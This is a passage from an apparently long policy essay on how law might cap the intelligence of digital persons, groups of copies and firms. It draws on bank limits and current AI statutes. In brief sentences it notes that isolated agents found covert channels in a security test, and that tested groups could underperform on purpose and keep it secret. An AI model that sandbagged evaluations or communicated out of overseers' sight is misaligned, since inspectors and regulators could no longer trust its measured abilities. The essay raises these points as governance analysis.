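$$EI(B \to A) + EI(A \to B).$$

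The system's integration, written $\Phi$, is this sum for the division where the sum is smallest after adjusting for the sizes of the parts. Two switches that each copy the other's last position have a $\Phi$ of 2 bits, since randomising either one makes the other equally likely to be on or off next. If each switch instead reverses its own position, $\Phi$ is zero.

List expects a firm's $\Phi$ to be low for three reasons. Its departments are fairly self-contained. Its board would keep much of its order even if some members began to act at random, because the others would respond sensibly. And most of the thinking happens within individual members rather than through their interactions.

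All three reasons would weaken as copies linked their minds more closely. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies to List that groups could in principle be integrated enough for consciousness. The theory itself is also controversial. Still, List's distinction matters for a cap because a firm can do harm whether or not it feels anything.

### A thousand copies under four rules

Suppose a digital person, Ines, is exactly as intelligent as the law allows. She makes 1,000 copies of herself, who work separately at first and then set up a firm with a board that decides for all of them. Next they link their brains so closely that each can use the others' memories and overhear their thoughts. Finally they merge into one mind far above the legal cap. The step at which Ines breaks the law depends on what the law counts as one mind.

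| What the law counts | Separate copies | Firm of copies | Closely linked copies | Merged mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running program | Legal | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Original person | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Stream of consciousness | Legal | Legal | Unclear | Illegal |
| Decision-maker | Legal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

A rule that counts programs is the easiest to apply and to evade. Engineers can run one mind as a thousand programs that constantly exchange data, or run a thousand minds inside one program. Ines could therefore merge and still truthfully tell the inspector that no program on her computers was above the limit.

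If the law sets one cap for each original person and adds up everything that person's copies can do, Ines breaks the cap with her first copy, whatever she does afterwards, because she was already at the limit. But the rule is oddly lenient on mergers between different people. If 1,000 strangers at the cap became one mind, that mind would perhaps have 1,000 allowances, one for each original person.

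It isn't clear whether a merged mind is the same person as the minds that formed it. Sotala and Valpola call the result of merging Albert and Bob "Albob". Some theories of personal identity imply that Albob is both men. Others hold that a person can't be identical to two people at once, so Albob is somebody new and both men have ceased to exist. If the law took that view, Albob might get a new allowance under the cap, but merging would also look rather like the death of both men.

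A rule about consciousness would start to apply somewhere between linking minds and merging them, and theorists disagree about whether there is an exact point. Tononi and Koch (2015) predict that if the connections between the halves of a brain gradually weakened, a tiny further change would suddenly turn one mind into two. They also think minds cannot overlap, so Ines's copies would stop being separate subjects once the whole became more integrated than its members. *Mind is uncountable* imagines a surgeon cutting the fibres one at a time, finds it implausible that any single fibre could make the difference, and concludes that there must be states between one mind and two.

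Even if Tononi and Koch are right, inspectors could not find the point. They would need a complete wiring diagram of the system, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that $\Phi$ is too hard to calculate for any large system. The measure also depends on physical hardware, so moving the copies to different machines might change the number of minds without changing what they could do. If Ines used something like an exocortex to give 1,000 streams of thought a shared memory, each stream might pass as a separate mind below the cap.

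Counting decision-makers fits the purpose of a cap best, since it identifies who is pursuing a goal. The rule would apply to Ines's copies once they had a board that settled what the group believed and wanted. But any well-run human company would be over the limit too, so the rule is in effect a cap on groups. Genewein and colleagues' choice to measure superintelligence against large teams of experts also leads toward a group cap. The rule would be hard to apply to copies with no board. Their values might be so similar that they acted as one without ever deciding anything together, and *How to Count AIs*, with its bundles of beliefs and desires, might treat them as a single agent from the start.

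### One upload, one vote

Elections also need a rule for counting minds, and Dearnaley proposes one in *3. Uploading*. Dearnaley argues that because an upload once had a body, the law should count the original biological person. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload inherits that person's vote. If the person survives, they share the vote with the upload and any further copies. Dearnaley calls this "One Upload, One Vote" and thinks it is the only solution that fits people's sense of fairness.

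Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their voting power with the copies. They argue that a restriction people would accept for humans who could duplicate themselves may also be acceptable for digital minds. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person.

The rule works well for votes because a vote is easy to divide. If Ines's 1,000 copies each have a thousandth of a vote, they have one vote between them however they organise themselves. But Dearnaley would also share out one set of human rights, which is much harder to defend. A copy can't have a thousandth of a right not to be tortured. And a shared right to life would do little to protect a copy who refused an illegal order if the other 999 could give up that right on its behalf.

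Sharing a vote also becomes less fair as copies grow apart. Two copies who had lived in different cities for 50 years, with different families and politics, would still have half a vote each. And the rule doesn't cover digital persons who never had a biological original.

Dearnaley doesn't extend his rule to capability, which he would control separately. Intelligence can't be divided among copies the way votes can, because a mind with a thousandth of Ines's intelligence would not be Ines or anyone else. But the law could divide her computing power. If she had to share one person's allowance among 1,000 copies, each could run at a thousandth of normal speed and would need about 2.7 years to do a day's thinking. Together they would do roughly as much work as one Ines.

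A shared allowance would put a real limit on groups of copies without requiring anyone to decide how many minds Ines had become. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes the same advantage of counting computations instead of individuals, but adds that someone still has to interpret the numbers. However, a shared allowance would not limit firms that hired 1,000 different people, and it would severely restrict someone who wanted a single copy for company.

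### Whether a vague boundary matters

Supporters of a cap can reply that the law often draws workable lines where the underlying boundary is vague. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, though nobody matures overnight. Under company law, whether two businesses count as one can depend on who controls them. The law can also count the same people differently for different purposes. In some countries, a married couple can file one tax return but still cast two votes.

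In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defends holding organised groups responsible for what they do, in a way that doesn't reduce to their members' responsibility. A legislature could therefore count Ines's firm as one agent when it caused harm and as 1,000 people when somebody wanted to delete its members, without settling what consciousness is.

This seems right, though incomplete. Vagueness alone doesn't defeat a cap, and the cases at both ends are clear. Two emulations who email each other are two minds, and a fully merged Ines, with one memory and one train of thought, is one mind above the limit.

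Evasion is a more serious problem than vagueness. Digital persons could redesign their connections to suit the law, whereas a seventeen-year-old can't become eighteen early. If the law treated a million links between two brains as a merger, digital persons could use 999,999. Businesses do this with tax thresholds, and tax authorities respond by looking at what an arrangement does instead of what its owners call it. Inspectors could do the same with minds, but they would have to understand how a group works internally, and the group might be cleverer than they are. Sotala and Valpola doubt that laws against merging would have much effect if merging had large advantages and was hard to police.

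The importance of drawing the line early and in the right place depends on when dangerous abilities appear. For work that divides well, such as searching software for security holes, Ines's copies would gain most of their power as soon as they formed a firm, so a ban on merging would come too late. But ordinary teams do badly at problems that one person has to hold in mind as a whole, and merging might help most with these. A ban on merging could keep this ability out of reach even if the line was fairly arbitrary, as long as it fell before the ability appeared. Nobody knows where that point is, because nobody has merged two minds. A cautious legislature would therefore have to set the limit low, and might then forbid the harmonized pair from sharing their feelings.

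## How an organisation could be capped, and at what cost

A legislature that capped whole organisations could avoid some arguments about where one mind ends and another begins. Inspectors would still need something to measure, such as the number of members, the computation the group uses, how much its members communicate, or how well the group performs on tests.

### Counting members

A cap on membership is suited to preventing dangers that come from large numbers. In the permanent dictatorship Shulman describes, copies of one loyal mind fill the army and the police, and the regime needs enough of them to watch everybody. A cap of 1,000 digital persons per organisation would rule that out if it also applied to the government.

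The same ceiling would limit research much less, because groups can get most of their benefit from relatively few members. When Zhan and colleagues tested groups of up to 1,024 AI agents on rebuilding a piece of software, a ceiling of 128 would have removed only a fifth of the benefit. A headcount also doesn't measure speed. A thousand emulations running a thousand times faster than humans can do a million years of work in one year.

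Counting members is also difficult because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, agents may vanish and reappear, copy themselves, or act through proxies and sub-agents. The count may therefore depend on when it is made. They propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Digital persons would have no owner, so each copy would need something more like a birth certificate. An organisation near the limit could also lower its count by merging some of its members.

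### Limiting computation

A limit on computation covers numbers and speed together. If a group has $n$ minds, each running at $s$ times human speed, and one mind at human speed needs $c$ operations per second, the group uses

$$C = n \times s \times c.$$

The lowest estimate Sotala cites for running an upload is $10^{18}$ operations per second. A ceiling of $10^{21}$ would therefore let a firm run 1,000 uploads at human speed, or ten at a hundred times human speed.

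Large amounts of computation are also hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators can see which companies are scaling up training by tracking the scarce chips and energy it takes. A company running a million emulations should be visible in the same way. Smaller groups would be harder to find. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a private machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. But they expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide.

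The bigger problem is that computation is a poor guide to ability. A ceiling on computation that allowed 1,000 uploads would also allow 100 million of the artificial minds Sotala imagined, which need only $10^{13}$ operations per second each. The ceiling would also loosen as software improved. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that better algorithms alone cut the computation a fixed AI workload needs by a factor of about 2.7 a year. At that rate, a ceiling that allowed 1,000 agents would allow about 135,000 five years later. To keep the ceiling equally strict, the legislature would have to keep taking computing power away from firms that had obeyed the law.

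Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how quickly such measures can go out of date. Regulators had assumed that a model's ability depended mainly on the computation used to train it. Then in 2024 OpenAI released o1, which does better the longer it thinks about a question, along with a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Regulators also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and computation spent producing artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but different states might answer them differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the limit. A limit on running minds would raise similar questions about paused copies and computers that a firm briefly rents abroad.

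### Limiting communication

A law could limit the links between minds, since minds that never communicate can't design an aircraft together. A group of $n$ members has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, which is 45 for ten members and 499,500 for a thousand. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a market of AI agents into compartments with firewalls between them. An agent that runs code could reach one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

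This kind of limit would work best against copies who had linked their minds, because they would exchange far more information than colleagues who talk or write. It would have little effect on work that needs little discussion. Zarov and colleagues found that separate copies did almost as well on average as a company of communicating specialists. Even the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem sent only about 270 messages each, roughly three an hour. Many office workers send more than that, although the agents' messages may have been longer and denser.

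Members could get around a limit by leaving notes in shared files or agreeing on signals. OpenAI's security test in July 2026 showed that agents can find a way to communicate even when their operators mean to isolate them. Copies might not need to communicate at all.

### Testing the whole group

Tests come closest to measuring what a cap is meant to limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for "collective capability signatures", signs that a network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general intelligence. An overseer would track the hardest tasks that the best teams of agents could do, how this changed over time, and how quickly new partnerships produced new abilities.

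Signatures like these make sense for networks of narrow AI agents, where general intelligence would be new. They are less helpful for firms of digital persons, because every aircraft manufacturer already does things that none of its engineers could do alone, and a national government does so in dozens of fields. Setting a cap would require deciding how much collective ability is too much, and then measuring it. If the limit were Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which involves ten-year projects, the only way to find out whether a group met it might be to let the group try.

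Tests also miss abilities nobody thought to test for. A network's ability might jump, so a group could pass an inspection and be far over the limit days later. Members could fail on purpose, and a group of loyal copies would be unusually good at keeping that secret. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if rules apply only once a developer's model shows dangerous abilities, the developer has a reason not to look for them. If developers stopped looking, the loss would be serious, because the public depends heavily on them to find out what their systems can do.

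It is also unclear what a firm that scored too high should do. It might have to break up its best team or stop using a method it had already learned.

The most workable group cap would probably screen organisations by how much computation they use, then test the ones flagged. It would leave most firms alone but miss a small group with unusually efficient minds.

### What a capped firm can buy

All four measures apply only inside the organisation, which can move its boundary by changing which jobs it does itself and which it buys from others. Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) argues that firms exist because buying from others has costs, such as those of finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and enforcing a contract. A firm does a job itself when that is cheaper than buying it, and it stops growing when one more job would cost as much to organise inside as to buy outside.

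A group cap changes where a firm stops growing, but it need not change what the firm can get done. Suppose a project needs 10,000 digital minds and the law allows 1,000 per organisation. The firm can keep 1,000 and hire nine other firms of the same size. If dealing with suppliers adds 20 percent to the cost of their work, the whole project costs 18 percent more. In general, when a project needs $N$ minds, the limit is $L$ and dealing with outsiders adds a share $t$, the extra cost is

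$$\left(1-\frac{L}{N}\right)t.$$

This never exceeds $t$, however large the project grows, so the cap would act as a moderate tax on work that is easy to buy.

Digital minds could make that tax very small. Tomašev and colleagues expect the density of agent networks to depend on the cost of deploying agents. Common standards could bring that cost close to zero, and agents might buy the skills they lack from each other. The cap would then be weakest in the kind of economy that made people want it.

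Some work is hard to contract out, though, such as a job that changes every hour or one that the firm wants to keep secret. A capped group planning a coup would have to tell its suppliers something, and they might refuse or call the police. A cap could therefore make large conspiracies riskier even if it did nothing to limit large projects. That benefit would disappear if the suppliers were other firms staffed by copies of the same person.

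Ball and Ramakrishnan list several ways courts can deal with companies that split up to avoid a rule. Judges can "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible, or pool the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking law tests whether they are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tests would work well on leading AI developers, because there are so few that any trick would be obvious. But a cap on every organisation would give regulators far more companies to watch.

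These tests also look mainly for shared owners and managers. Under US banking law, a company controls a bank if it has 25 percent of any class of voting shares, chooses most of the directors, or otherwise has a controlling influence (Federal Reserve, *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies*, 2014). Ten firms run by copies of one person might share no owner or director and still pursue the same plan. The law could count these firms together because the copies share an original, but that would not cover unrelated suppliers. If the law also counted suppliers, it would have to count their suppliers too, and so on until it treated most of the economy as one organisation over the limit.

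### Limits on banks and early corporations

Legislatures have put numerical limits on organisations before, but for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Antitrust law, likewise, is about market power.

Two American rules limit how large a bank can become by buying other companies. A 1994 law generally stops a bank from buying another in a different state if it would end up with more than 10 percent of the country's insured deposits. A Federal Reserve rule, which took effect in 2015, generally stops any takeover that would give one company more than 10 percent of all financial companies' liabilities. Neither limit stops a bank from growing by attracting customers. Zillman and Murray (2023), in *The 1994 regulatory loophole that led to Jamie Dimon’s First Republic coup*, report that the three largest banks had all been above the deposit limit since 2014. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, held over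 16 percent. It could still buy First Republic Bank in 2023 because the law makes an exception for buying banks that are about to fail.

The limit did not stop the biggest bank from growing in an emergency. A group cap would face the same pressure in a pandemic or a war, when the government would most want a very capable organisation.

Congress also limited any one bank's share of deposits within a state to 30 percent, but let each state change the limit. According to ILSR, an institute that campaigns against concentrated economic power, more than 15 states abolished the limit within ten years. The banking industry had often lobbied for the change, and many of the bills passed without mention in the local press.

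Wells Fargo is the best example of a limit that held. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, in response to "widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns" (quoted in Banking Dive). *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* found that the bank's assets barely moved between the end of 2017 and early 2025, while those of other large American banks grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025, after Wells Fargo improved its governance and risk management and outsiders reviewed the changes (Federal Reserve, 2025).

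The cap on Wells Fargo's assets shows that a regulator can hold one large organisation to a numerical limit for seven years. But a bank's assets already appear in audited accounts, while its intelligence does not, and the cap didn't stop Wells Fargo from hiring cleverer people. The cap was also temporary, and the bank could end it by reforming. A government could similarly use a group cap to penalise organisations that had shown they couldn't be trusted. That would be easier to justify than a cap on everyone, but it would come too late if an organisation's first offence was a coup.

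American states once set more general limits on corporations by restricting how much capital each could have, but these limits disappeared. In a 1933 Supreme Court dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis recalled that New York had begun with limits as low as $50,000 for some kinds of business. By the 1880s it allowed $5 million, and it dropped that maximum in 1890. Brandeis thought the states had concluded that the limits were futile, not that large corporations were harmless, because a company could incorporate in a more permissive state and carry on its business as before. New Jersey in particular earned a great deal from companies that did so. A country that capped its organisations would have the same problem with any country that did not, and a digital firm could relocate much faster than a railway could.

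### Rules for models and rules for companies

No law caps the intelligence of an AI system or an organisation. But recent AI laws use numerical thresholds, and lawmakers have had to decide whether to measure the model or the company that makes it.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for individual models. Its *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It was still $10^{25}$ in the July 2026 version of the Act.

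California uses both kinds of test. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers that, together with companies under common control, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All developers of such models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

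New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two tests. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). KPMG reports that California's law took effect in January 2026 and that the other two take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's is in force in December 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to such state laws, but also an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety plans.

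Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base regulation mainly on the company. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A bank's products change all the time, and a failure anywhere in the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so it makes more sense to regulate the bank. As an illustration, they suggest covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

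Part of their argument is that hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each took too little training to reach a threshold. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one is a very capable agent without secret knowledge about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. A rule applied to each model separately would miss the danger, but a rule for the company that owns both could cover it. Other risks don't come from a model at all, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system.

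If dangerous abilities spread to thousands of small developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending-based test will miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

All of these thresholds trigger duties to plan, test, report or submit to audits. A developer that fulfils these duties may train a model a thousand times larger, or run a million copies of it. Governments come closer to a cap when they stop a model altogether. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of advanced models, on criteria it has not specified. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could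 halt a dangerous model's development or use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

These laws would do little about emulations. Emulations would come from brain scans rather than training, so even a million of them might use none of the operations that the American laws count towards their $10^{26}$ threshold. If legislators counted the computation needed to run minds instead, a single emulation would pass that threshold in about three years, and a firm of 1,000 in just over a day. A company test would adapt more easily, since a firm of emulations would still have revenue, but legislators would need to rewrite the definitions that limit these laws to AI developers.

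### What a group cap would cost

A cap low enough to prevent dangerous projects would also prevent some very good ones. In 2015 two teams at the physics laboratory CERN published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, with more than 5,000 authors. Under a limit of 1,000 minds per organisation, they would have had to work as half a dozen separate groups under contract. That would probably have done little lasting harm to physics. A group racing to make a vaccine might lose weeks, which would matter much more.

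Exempting good causes would be difficult, because much of the knowledge behind a vaccine is also useful for a biological weapon. A cap that covered defenders might also leave everyone else less safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if dangerous AI spreads widely, protecting hospitals and power grids will take massive investment, and probably the most advanced models.

A general limit on groups would also restrict freedom of association, because it would apply to churches, unions and political parties as well as firms. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments restrict association when public safety requires it, but a government would have to show that a milder rule would fail. Enforcement would also intrude on privacy, since inspectors can't count a group's members without knowing who they are. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not make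 the civil rights organisation NAACP hand over its membership lists, partly because earlier disclosures had led to members being threatened and losing their jobs. A limit on communication would intrude even more, because somebody would have to monitor who was talking to whom.

A narrower cap, covering only commercial firms or only groups of copies, could avoid some of this. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings with the same moral status need not live under identical rules, and that the ease of copying may justify special rules for how digital minds reproduce. Someone barred from making a thousandth copy could still join any union or party. That restriction seems a much smaller loss than a ban on joining other people, but a cap only on groups of copies would leave firms that hired thousands of different digital persons uncapped.

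Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that misaligned AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public. Digital persons who had done nothing wrong would have at least as good a claim to it.

### The enforcer above the cap

Any organisation that enforces a group cap will almost certainly exceed it. If one inspector can keep track of 100 digital persons, a society of a million needs 10,000 inspectors. A limit of 1,000 minds per organisation would therefore forbid the agency meant to enforce it. The government could divide the work among ten agencies of 1,000 each, but they would have to share information and follow common orders, which is what a firm would do to evade the cap.

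So the government would need an exemption. California's definition of catastrophic risk already excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same exclusion in New York and Illinois. These laws do so because American states have little power to regulate federal agencies. An exemption from a group cap would matter much more, because the government would be the only organisation legally able to run a million loyal copies. Anyone who captured the government would face no private rival of comparable ability.

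Bostrom and Shulman write that better coordination at the top can help a state control cartels and criminal groups, but can also make a despot harder to overthrow and less dependent on other people's support. They want several parts of society to jointly supervise and control any AI police or military force. ARI's 72-hour limit applies a similar principle to emergency orders, because an official who wants to continue one has to persuade a judge.

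Safeguards like these divide power without making the state less capable. People who would govern groups without a cap favour much the same methods, and the safeguards could fail in the same way if one part of the state outgrew the rest. A group cap would leave fewer organisations needing such controls, but the one left, the state, would be the most powerful of all. Other countries might still keep it in check, as long as they had not capped their own governments.
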